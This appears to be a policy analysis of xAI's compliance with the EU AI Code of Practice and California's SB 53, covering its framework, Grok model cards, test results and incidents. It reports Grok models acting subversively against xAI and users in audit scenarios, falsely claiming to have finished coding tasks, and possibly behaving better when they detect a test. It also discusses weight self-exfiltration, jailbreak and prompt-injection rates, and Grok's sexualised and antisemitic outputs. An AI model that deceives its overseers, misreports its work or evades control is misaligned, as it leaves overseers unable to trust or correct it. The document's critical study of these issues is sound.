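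That promise comes almost word for word from Measure 4.2, but xAI softened the steps that follow it. Under the Code, a company that finds a risk unacceptable will withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. xAI writes that it "may" limit features to trusted users, add controls for certain kinds of customer or repeat the assessment. It does not mention withdrawing or recalling a model here, though its section on incidents says it may temporarily shut a system down.

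Even if xAI published tiers, that would not show it had set them in the right place. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that compliance still depends partly on providers' own criteria, and that nobody compels providers to disclose what they count as safe, or when they stop testing, as decisions they have made. The Code partly answers this objection, because Measure 4.1 requires a company to justify its tiers as well as define them. A regulator can challenge a weak justification, but xAI's public text doesn't give one.

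### Safeguards and security

xAI does best on Commitment 5. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are appropriate to the risk and hold up when people try to defeat them. Its examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access. xAI describes all of these. It also says it continually tests Grok against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

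The framework is weaker on loss of control. Its passage on mitigating this risk calls the scenarios "speculative" and then mostly describes how to measure a model's tendency toward deception or sycophancy and how to build more realistic tests, but measuring these tendencies does not reduce them. xAI mentions scalable oversight and training against deception elsewhere. These are real safeguards, but xAI doesn't explain how either works or what it would do if a model tried to get round them.

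Measure 6.1 requires a Security Goal, which states the attackers the company intends to protect its models against. It must cover insiders, "non-state external threats" and other expected attackers. The Code's glossary defines non-state external threats as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Insiders include the AI models themselves, in case one tries to copy its own weights out of storage.

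xAI writes that it "will maintain a documented Security Goal" and review it every year. It does not publish the goal, but it names the kinds of attacker the goal will cover: sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and others it can foresee. That list is already a large part of what Measure 6.1 asks for, and by naming state-sponsored attackers xAI goes beyond the Code's explicit minimum. What is missing is any indication of strength. "State-sponsored" could mean a small group with some government money or a major intelligence service, and the defences needed are very different. Nor does "will maintain" make clear whether the document existed in June.

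Measure 6.2 and Appendix 4 set out the protections themselves. Besides encryption, access controls and monitoring, xAI describes defences against distillation, in which a rival collects a model's written reasoning in bulk to train a cheaper copy. It says nothing of some others that the Code lists:

- a register of every device that holds the weights
- background checks on staff who could reach them
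- regular inspection of data centres for intruders
- hardware that shields the weights while a model is running

These omissions matter little, because a company may use different protections if they achieve the same goals, and the detailed account belongs in the Model Report. Part of xAI's security section is about the privacy of users' data, which is a different problem from model theft.

### Outside evaluators and the people in charge

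Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires a company to have independent evaluators test a model as part of the full assessment before release. The company can skip this only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules.

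xAI's framework describes neither role. It mentions "human expert red-teaming", which means experts attacking the model to find its weaknesses, but the experts could be its own staff. The exemption for similarly safe models is unlikely to help with each new flagship, because the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The outside cyber testing mentioned in the Grok 4.6 card suggests that xAI already does some of this, for one of the four specified risks.

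The AI Office is still deciding which external evaluators count as qualified and independent. It presented a scoring system to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and its views may still change, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. xAI can fairly say that it doesn't know exactly which evaluators will satisfy the AI Office, but it could still say that it uses external evaluators.

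Commitment 8 deals with responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this commitment, sets out the four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 and confirms that a company must describe their allocation in its framework. The Code also gives an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

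- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks that work and does not also run research or products.
- **Assurance:** someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the system is adequate.

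The Code lets xAI identify those responsible by job title or committee instead of by name. xAI refers only to "risk owners", who reduce the risks assigned to them and watch for incidents. This role corresponds to the Code's ownership responsibility, but xAI does not say whether risk owners are executives or engineers. It does not mention the other three responsibilities. SpaceX's purchase of xAI makes this omission more of a problem, because readers cannot tell whether oversight lies with SpaceX's board, a body inside xAI or nobody in particular.

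Measure 8.2 adds that those responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so the finding rests on what the company had published by early June and is weaker evidence than it sounds. But if the finding is wrong, xAI could easily have corrected it by describing the team in its framework.

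### What may exist out of public view

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of their framework "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The Code does not specify who decides what is necessary. Signatories may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they do not have to publish a framework summary if all their models count as similarly safe or safer.

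The AI Office sees much more. Measure 1.4 entitles it to the unredacted framework and every unredacted update within five business days of the company's approval. On request, it can also get detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, tests and safeguards, and records of the key decisions about risk (Measure 10.1).

xAI does not call the June document a summary. Still, it refers to several things that the document does not contain, including risk tiers, a Security Goal and the risk scenarios that it says it has developed. Either these exist in some other file or xAI has described work that it had not finished. The AI Office may already know which. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

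A fuller, unpublished framework would most easily explain the missing Security Goal, since a company has good reason not to tell attackers exactly how strong its defences are. It could also explain why the tiers, their safeguards and the forecasts are missing, if xAI regards its test scores and plans as commercially sensitive. The missing changelog could be in the unpublished version too. Secrecy is a less convincing reason for omitting the allocation of responsibility, the use of outside evaluators and the treatment of manipulation, because a general description of any of them would reveal very little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has public sections on all three. xAI could have left them out simply to keep a summary short, but that would be an odd choice, since it included two complete lists of the Code's example methods.

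Other gaps would remain even if xAI had sent the AI Office an excellent document. Measure 3.5 requires a company to publish its criteria for selecting the evaluators who get access after release, so a confidential file would not satisfy it. The framework does not include these criteria, though xAI may have posted them elsewhere. The weaker wording is also difficult to explain as summarising, since "will" is no longer than "may". If the full version commits xAI to running tests at each trigger point, a public version that says it "may" run them is inaccurate.

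If xAI has risk tiers it hasn't published, they would help its case with the AI Office. They wouldn't help in California, because three of the Code's four risk domains overlap with catastrophic risk under SB 53 and the June framework describes no redactions.

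## Do the Grok model cards meet the duty to report on each new model?

The Grok model cards only partly meet California's duty under SB 53. xAI published the Grok 4.6 card on the day it released the model, but the Grok 4.5 card is dated six days after the launch, and SB 53 allows no delay. Both cards omit some simple facts the statute lists and contain little evidence on whether people could lose control of the models. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI claims that the model scores below safety thresholds that xAI's published framework does not state. The cards cannot show whether xAI has met the equivalent European duty, because xAI's Model Reports are confidential.

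### What each report must contain

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report that gives seven facts about a new model:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
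- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put this summary in a model card, so xAI does not need a separate transparency report. The statute sets no minimum number of tests and no pass mark. But the summary must cover the assessments the company carried out under its own framework, so each card should show what xAI did to meet the commitments in that framework.

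The Model Report, which Commitment 7 of the Code describes, goes much further.

| | SB 53 transparency report | Model Report under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | Before or at deployment | By the time the model goes on the EU market |
| Description of the model | The seven facts above | Architecture, training, capabilities, versions, expected uses and intended behaviour, including the system prompt |
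| Risk assessment | Summaries of assessments and results | All relevant test results, how the company obtained them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation |
| Decision to release | Other steps taken under the framework | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, with safety margins and the conditions that would undermine it |
| Outside evaluators | How far they took part | Their available reports, or a justification for using none |

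Unlike SB 53, the Code lets a company deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

### When a report is due

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. The reporting duty applies to new frontier models and to "substantially modified" versions of existing ones. xAI's framework gives no test for a substantial modification.

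The AI Act's duty depends on a different event, "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the EU. A company makes a model available when it supplies the model for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Model card | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | On or before 7 April | 7 April | Same day at best |
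| Grok 4.3 | 27 May, on Google Cloud | Google Cloud links to a card in its own catalogue | Unclear |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 14 July, revised 20 July | Six days late |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 12 August, revised 17 August | Same day |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | Cursor's announcement refers to an official card | Probably the same day |

The date Google gives for Grok 4.3 may be later than xAI's own release. The date for Grok 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE (2026), and the date for Grok 4.7 comes from Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). xAI probably published the Grok 4.7 card when it released the model, since Cursor referred readers to the card when it introduced the model.

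Grok 4.5 is the clearest problem, because its model card was five or six days late. Axios covered the launch on 8 July. Musk had set general availability for 9 July, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), and Park gives the same date for the public launch. The card is dated 14 July, and SpaceXAI kept that as the original date when it revised the document on 20 July, so an earlier card is unlikely. Park also stated in the headline that the model had shipped without a card. Park's article is weak evidence by itself, because Forkast describes its author as a "Forkast mind", which may mean an AI system, but it agrees with the dates on xAI's own document.

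xAI could reply that its launch announcement served as the transparency report, since the statute doesn't require a particular format. That would work only if the announcement summarised the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. xAI could also argue that Grok 4.5 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training and needed no report, a claim that outsiders cannot check. Otherwise, the delay looks like a breach.

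The Code would have allowed more time. If xAI placed Grok 4.5 on the EU market on 8 July and quickly sent an interim report, it could have submitted the full Model Report as late as 29 July. The AI Office has less reason to be lenient about Grok 4.6, which reached the EU market ten days after the Commission's first-year allowance for signatories ended.

It is also debatable whether Grok 4.6 is a new model. In its training summary, SpaceXAI calls it a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5" but gives it a separate date of entry to the EU market. The extra training ran longer than it had for Grok 4.5, and xAI calls the result its most capable model to date, which makes it hard to argue that the changes are insubstantial. The answer makes little difference under the Code, because a company that deliberately changes a model must finish updating the Model Report before it offers the changed version. Grok 4.7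 is a simpler case because it has a new base model (the model produced by the first phase of training).

### Private and public betas

xAI ran a private beta of Grok 4.5 at SpaceX and Tesla before launching it. If the beta counted as deployment, the transparency report was due even earlier.

SpaceX owns xAI, so xAI could reasonably argue that SpaceX's staff are not a third party. That argument is harder to make for Tesla, a separate listed company, even though Musk runs both. Tesla's access would still fall outside the definition if its main purpose was to evaluate the model. PYMNTS reported that xAI was widening access after positive feedback from beta testing, which supports the view that evaluation was the main purpose. But engineers usually test a coding model by using it for their work. If Tesla's staff were mainly getting work done and feedback was a by-product, xAI had deployed the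 model. The answer depends on the terms of the beta and on how Tesla's staff used the model.

Public betas are an easier case, because the statutory test is the primary purpose of the access. A developer might argue that every beta user is helping to evaluate the model, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form mainly wants an answer. If the beta label were enough, a company could avoid reporting indefinitely by keeping it. In Europe, a free beta open to the public would ordinarily count as making the model available, because the AI Act's definition covers supply free of charge.

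xAI wrote in its Grok 4.20 card, dated 7 April, that the model was already available to the public through its web and mobile apps. If that access began before 7 April, the card was late, whatever xAI called the release.

xAI can also release a model to new users after publishing its card. It released Grok 4.5 and 4.6 first to software developers, businesses and Cursor's users, and planned to add them to its consumer apps and X later. SB 53 doesn't require a second report if the model stays the same. But xAI applies some filters only "on some deployment surfaces", so the card's results may not reflect the protection in products that get the model later.

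### The seven basic facts

The basic facts are the easiest part of the duty, and xAI provided more of them in April than in July or August.

| Required fact | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Given | Given through links | Given through links |
| Contact | Email address | None | None in the main text |
| Release date | None | None | Not labelled, but matches the card's date |
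| Languages | Names five and mentions several dozen others | None listed | None listed |
| Output | Text | Implied to be text | Text |
| Intended uses | Given | Given | Given |
| Restrictions | Given | Given | Given |

xAI may provide the missing details elsewhere on its websites, but the statute requires them in the report. These omissions probably did no harm, and a regulator might treat them as minor. They are also hard to defend, because they involve no trade secrets and no judgement about risk.

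Without a list of supported languages, readers of the later cards cannot tell how many languages xAI's general refusal test left out. For Grok 4.6, xAI ran that test in six languages: English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. If the model supports as many languages as Grok 4.20, the test left out most of them.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The cards contain more evidence on biological and chemical weapons than on any other catastrophic risk. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI ran most of its tests for these risks without the usual safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and tested refusals separately. This is sound because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and someone may find a way around the refusal.

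| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| WMDP, biology | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| ProtocolQA, on finding the main mistake in a laboratory procedure | 87.0% | 79.6% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical research skills | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| BioUseBench, refusals of the riskiest dual-use questions | 83.3% | 90.7% |

The first five rows measure knowledge and skill, so a higher score means a more capable and possibly more dangerous model. The results are mixed, which fits xAI's statement that the overall increase in dual-use ability is limited.

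The later cards omit the human scores that would put these figures in context. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI gave human baselines of 22 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, 61 per cent on WMDP biology and 43 per cent on WMDP chemistry. Grok 4.6 therefore scored about three times the human baseline on practical virology problems. xAI cautioned in April that these baselines probably understate what experts can do in areas they know well. A written test is also much easier than laboratory work. Even so, developers should disclose in a summary of catastrophic risk when a model outperforms people on a test of dangerous skills.

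xAI also changed its account of how it had tested Grok 4.5. On 14 July, SpaceXAI wrote that it had scored the WMDP tests with safeguards in place. Six days later it wrote that it had run them without any, but the scores were identical. The revision probably corrects a mistake in the description. The difference is important, because safeguards could have made the model look less knowledgeable than it was.

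The revision also introduced an apparent mistake. Its scores for DeepSearchQA, a test of searching the web, are identical to those for RelBench, an unrelated test of database predictions. As a result, Grok 4.5's DeepSearchQA score appears to fall from 85.3 to 38.4 per cent. xAI used the original figure again in the Grok 4.6 card. The error suggests that nobody checked the revised card closely, though it has nothing to do with safety.

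For radiological and nuclear weapons, xAI reports only whether the models refuse requests. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 both scored 97.9 per cent on FORTRESS-RN, a set of questions from Scale AI. Neither card reports a test of what the model knows about these weapons. In its December framework, xAI judged this risk acceptable, partly because governments strictly control nuclear materials, but neither card repeats or updates that assessment.

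### Cyberattacks

Grok 4.6 reproduced 79.7 per cent of the known software vulnerabilities in CyberGym, compared with 79.0 per cent for Grok 4.5. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can break into copies of real web applications, its score rose from 35.2 to 39.8 per cent. It gained most on an internal test of fixing security flaws, where its score rose from 49.4 to 58.7 per cent. These results broadly support xAI's statement that the model improved mainly in defence, although it also became better at attacking.

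xAI measured the effect of its safeguards with HackerBench, which it developed itself. With safeguards on, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 per cent of harmful and dual-use requests and refused none of the harmless ones. Deutscher reports that, according to the company, Grok 4.7 set a record on this benchmark. Since xAI wrote the test and chose which requests a model should refuse, such a record is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

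The cards no longer include two tests on which Grok's results had worsened. AgentHarm measures how often a model acting as an agent carries out openly malicious tasks, such as fraud or cybercrime, and AgentDojo measures how often prompt injection succeeds. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported failure rates of 14 per cent on AgentHarm and 5 per cent on AgentDojo with reasoning on, and 4 and 1 per cent with it off. For Grok 4.20, the rates were 30 per cent on AgentHarm and 33 per cent on AgentDojo.

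xAI gives no result for either test in the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards, even though it promotes both models for long tasks that they carry out on their own. The Grok 4.6 card does include some related evidence, such as a 1.0 per cent success rate for jailbreaks spread over long conversations. This does not replace the missing results. An agent can follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page even when its user has asked for something harmless.

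SB 53 requires xAI to summarize the assessments it carried out under its framework, but does not require it to keep using a particular test. If xAI ran AgentHarm and AgentDojo on the newer models as part of those assessments, the cards should include the results. It would help readers to know why if xAI stopped running them.

### Loss of control and manipulation

One of the catastrophic risks in SB 53 is a model evading the control of its developer or user. The relevant evidence in the Grok 4.6 card consists mainly of two short tests. One measures how often the model lies under pressure (1.90 per cent), and the other how often it gives up a correct answer because the user confidently asserts a wrong one (0.04 per cent).

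Both are useful measures of reliability, but neither comes close to testing for the event the statute describes. A model could answer honestly in both tests and still copy itself to another computer if it had the skill and a reason to. The Grok 4.5 card has the same two tests and two others, one of political and factual bias and one of whether the model falsely claims to have finished a coding task. xAI scored 84 per cent of Grok 4.5's reports in the coding test as true. That test, which the Grok 4.6 card does not include, is arguably the most relevant of the four, since people supervising an agent depend on its account of its own work.

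xAI had published much better evidence in April. For Grok 4.20 it ran an automated audit that placed the model in detailed scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The model acted subversively against xAI in 4 per cent of the relevant scenarios and against the user in 14 per cent, down from 12 and 23 per cent for Grok 4. In some of these cases it was responding to evidence of extreme harm, such as a plan to flood a village. When system prompts encouraged misuse, its rate of cooperation rose to 32 per cent, from 16 per cent for Grok 4. xAI also measured how often the model remarked that it might be in a test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

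Neither the Grok 4.5 card nor the 4.6 card contains anything similar, and this is the most serious gap in their content. In the June framework, xAI listed "simulated deployments" in sandboxes among its tests for loss of control. If xAI ran these tests for Grok 4.6, it should have summarised the results in the card. If it did not, it may have failed to follow its own framework, which would be a separate breach.

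xAI also stopped reporting on manipulation. In the Grok 4.20 card it used MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to get another to say a secret word without using the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games against an older and smaller Grok model, and xAI concluded that it posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. Even xAI called the test "particularly simple", and tricking a small model reveals little about influencing voters. But the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards have no test of manipulation at all.

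This omission is probably lawful in California, because manipulation is not on SB 53's list of catastrophic risks. In Europe, manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess. xAI may have tested for it and sent the results only to the AI Office, as the Code allows. But a Model Report with only the card's tests would not comply with the Code.

### Outside evaluators and the decision to release

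xAI thanks 14 evaluation partners at the end of the Grok 4.6 card. Most of them ran tests of coding, office work, law or engineering design. Scale AI is the only one that the card credits with a safety result, the refusals on radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI does not name the evaluators who tested the unrestricted version for cyber skills. Its single sentence about them leaves out what they tested, how long they had and whether they disagreed about anything.

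SB 53 requires xAI to report the extent to which third parties took part, but not to name them. A single sentence is probably just enough to meet the duty for cyberattacks. xAI mentions no outside assessment of Grok 4.6's biological capabilities or loss of control, or of catastrophic risk from Grok 4.5. If there was none, xAI should have said so, because a report on the extent of third-party involvement should also state when there was none.

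The Grok 4.20 card was somewhat better. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the model and asked them to test its refusals and look for deception and scheming, but the card included none of their findings. Under the Code, the AI Office should receive any available reports from independent evaluators, so the Office may know much more than the card discloses.

The cards also contain very little about "other steps" under the framework. The Grok 4.6 card describes the safeguards but does not mention the finding of acceptable risk that xAI's framework requires before release, who made that finding, or what safety margin xAI used. In April, xAI had at least stated that Grok 4.20 did not pose significantly more risk than earlier models. xAI says the "primary purpose" of the Grok 4.6 card is to detail the model's capabilities, and only about a quarter of its pages deal with safety.

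### A worked example: the two limits of December 2025

Four cards contain results relevant to the two limits xAI dropped in June, one on lying under pressure (the MASK test) and one on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions. Both limits were already in place when xAI released Grok 4.1. The results show that even a numerical limit is hard to check when the tests keep changing.

| Card | Lies under pressure | Harmful requests of all kinds answered | Biology and chemistry requests not blocked |
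|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | 7% | Filter missed 3% in biology, 0% in chemistry |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | 5% | Same filter |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 0% | No figure |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | 1.1% | 2.1% in biology, 3.3% in chemistry |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | 0.93% | 0% in both |
| December limit | Under 50% | None | Under 5% |

On these figures, every model met both limits, though Grok 4.1 came within one percentage point of failing on honesty. By July, the reported rate of dishonesty had fallen almost to zero, but much of that improvement may come from changes to the test. xAI used the standard MASK questions for Grok 4.1 and a "modified version" for Grok 4.20, without explaining what it had changed. For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, it used a dataset derived from MASK and stopped counting an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. That change is reasonable,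 because playing a role is not lying, but it means that nobody can compare 0.67 per cent with 27 per cent, or with a limit that xAI set for the original test.

The comparison in the Grok 4.20 card may have a similar flaw. xAI wrote that the model was significantly more honest than Grok 4, whose dishonesty rate it gave as 43 per cent. It had published the same figure for Grok 4 in November, using the unmodified test. Either modifying the test did not change Grok 4's score, or xAI compared results from two different tests.

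The 5 per cent limit applied only to restricted biology and chemistry questions. Grok 4.1's rate of 7 per cent comes from a test covering harmful requests of every kind, so it does not show a breach. The closest published figures for Grok 4.1 are the error rates of its input filter, which is meant to block restricted questions before they reach the model. The filter missed 3 per cent of biology questions and none of the chemistry questions. The model might have refused some of the questions the filter missed, so the whole system probably answered a smaller share of restricted questions than these figures suggest.

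The filter missed far more when the questions included prompt injection, with miss rates of 20 per cent in biology and 12 per cent in chemistry. xAI never specified whether the limit covered such attacks, so it is unclear whether these figures would have counted towards it.

The broad refusal test also changed. To its credit, xAI disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that it had accidentally used only English prompts for earlier models, so their scores were not comparable with the new ones. For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, it described a new set of requests, with intentions ranging from obvious to well hidden.

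The Grok 4.20 row matters most because xAI published that card while both limits were legally binding in California. The card gives a figure for honesty but none for restricted biology and chemistry questions. Instead, xAI wrote that its filter "refuses almost all direct requests" for such knowledge. xAI copied that sentence from the Grok 4.1 card, where it summarised a table of results, but left out the table. Grok 4.20 probably met the biology and chemistry limit, since it answered almost no harmful requests in the broader test, but the card does not demonstrate this.

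By July, xAI had changed how it used the MASK honesty test. It wrote in the Grok 4.5 card that low dishonesty was "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". This was accurate under the new framework, but two weeks earlier MASK had been a condition of release.

Grok 4.6's rate of dishonesty was almost three times that of Grok 4.5, though still very low. xAI corrected the Grok 4.6 figure on 17 August and recorded this in a changelog, which doesn't include the old figure or the cause of the error.

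### The claim about safety thresholds

In its July card, xAI described Grok 4.5's dual-use knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" without identifying the threshold. For Grok 4.6, xAI wrote that its framework "defines the capability thresholds and associated risk domains" and that the model scored below the thresholds on dual-use knowledge. But neither the June framework nor the December one sets a threshold for such knowledge.

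SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. xAI's claim concerns both its framework and the danger of biological and chemical weapons, so either prohibition could apply.

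If xAI has no such thresholds, the claim is false. If it has them in an unpublished version of the framework, the claim may be true but still misleading, because readers would expect to find them in the published version. A court would then have to decide whether the error was material. It probably was, because the threshold claim is xAI's main stated reason for concluding that the model would give only limited help to "an already-trained actor". xAI could answer that readers can judge for themselves because it also published the scores. That argument has some merit, but a score of 67.4 per cent means little to a reader who knows neither the threshold nor the human baseline.

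The good-faith exception applies only if the statement was also reasonable in the circumstances. An employee might honestly have believed that the framework contained thresholds, perhaps because an internal version did. Without such a version, the belief would be harder to justify as reasonable, since the published framework is short and anyone preparing the card could have checked it. The claim also remained after xAI revised the card on 17 August, which makes an accidental error less likely.

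xAI's best defence would be an internal document from before 12 August that sets out the thresholds, together with a record that staff compared Grok 4.6's scores with them. With that evidence, xAI would probably qualify for the exception. Without it, this sentence would be the most legally exposed statement in any of the cards. xAI could correct it by publishing the thresholds or, if there are none, by withdrawing the claim.

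## Must xAI report its incidents, and has it done so?

xAI probably had no duty to report any of Grok's best-known incidents to California. In Europe it probably had to report one of them, the sexualised images of women and children that Grok produced in December 2025 and January 2026, although xAI has reasonable arguments against this. Two earlier incidents, in May and July 2025, happened before either reporting duty took effect. The public cannot tell whether xAI reported the images, because both regimes keep incident reports confidential.

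### What California counts as an incident

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident that a frontier developer must report:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
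- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable without causing harm. The exception for tests covers the subversive behaviour in the Grok 4.20 audit, because xAI designed those scenarios to provoke it. xAI might have to report similar deception if it happened while Grok was helping engineers with real work, because the duty also covers internal use.

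The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report can be short, but it must include the incident's date, why it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that late amendments added the words "death or bodily injury" to the definition. Those words exclude many incidents, including the theft of a model that nobody has yet misused. SB 53 also did not cover a serious OpenAI incident in 2026, which prompted amendments.

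### What Europe counts as an incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the Act's definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

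- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that any one of these is enough and that none ranks above the others. The deadlines in Commitment 9 of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident.

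| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

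Cybersecurity breaches are not on the Act's own list, and the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act covers recent hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

Under the Code, a company must report an incident even without proof if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The initial report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company must update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report must include a root cause analysis, so the Code requires much more explanation than California does.

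The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. xAI therefore had a template to follow when the image incident began the next month.

### What happened, and what xAI disclosed

| Incident | xAI's public response | Duty under SB 53 | Duty in the EU |
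|---|---|---|---|
| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | Explanation on X the next day | None, not yet law | None, not yet in force |
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Removed posts at once, explained four days later | None, not yet law | None, not yet in force |
| Sexualised images, December 2025 and January 2026 | Limited the feature by 9 January, statement on 14 January | Very unlikely | Probable |

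On 14 May 2025 Grok's account on X began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory alleging an organised killing of the country's white population. The next day xAI wrote on X that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the bot's system prompt (its standing instructions) without authorisation. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review before staff could change them and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

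Despite that monitoring, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X on 8 July, some of them praising Adolf Hitler. xAI said it had removed the content and was taking technical steps to prevent more, according to CADE's *EU urges stronger AI oversight after Grok controversy*. On 12 July it apologised and said that an update to code outside the underlying language model had made Grok echo extremist posts by users for about 16 hours. The Nightly's *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts* reports that the Commission called xAI's representatives to a technical meeting.

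xAI did not have to report either incident. Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 almost two months later. The Code did not exist in May, and the Commission published it two days after the July posts began. xAI's public explanations were fairly quick and specific, and the one in May came sooner than either regime would now require for an incident of that kind.

Neither incident would fall under SB 53 today unless it had caused death or injury. The position under EU law is less certain. The May replies spread a false and inflammatory claim, but it is hard to identify a duty that they infringed. The case is stronger for the July posts, because EU law requires member states to criminalise public incitement to racial or religious hatred, and large platforms have duties to deal with illegal content.

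The image incident was much more serious. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how, in late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to alter it with a short written request. Users had Grok undress women and children in images and place children in sexualised positions. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, but "or more" is too confident because the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the figure from a sample.

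The company had limited the feature by 9 January, according to a news report in the OECD's *EU Criticizes and Restricts Grok AI for Generating Sexualized Images* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database. On 14 January X stated that xAI had restricted image editing and blocked images of people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal", but it did not name the countries, DW reported. In the statement, X described what xAI had changed but not how the failure had happened. The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), an entry from 3 February, records new cases of such images.

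### Why SB 53 almost certainly excludes the images

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, while users were still making the images. Nobody stole Grok's weights, and nothing suggests that Grok deceived xAI. Loss of control counts under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no published account of the incident describes either.

The last possible category is the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, and the incident does not qualify because the harm did not come from any of the kinds of conduct that SB 53 lists. Grok did not help anyone to make a weapon or escape anyone's control. The remaining kind is a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but a person asked for each image. It is also hard to describe thousands of separate requests as a single incident. An advocate for the victims could argue that more than 50 people suffered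 "serious injury", since SB 53 does not define the term and it could include psychological injury, but that would not meet the conduct requirement.

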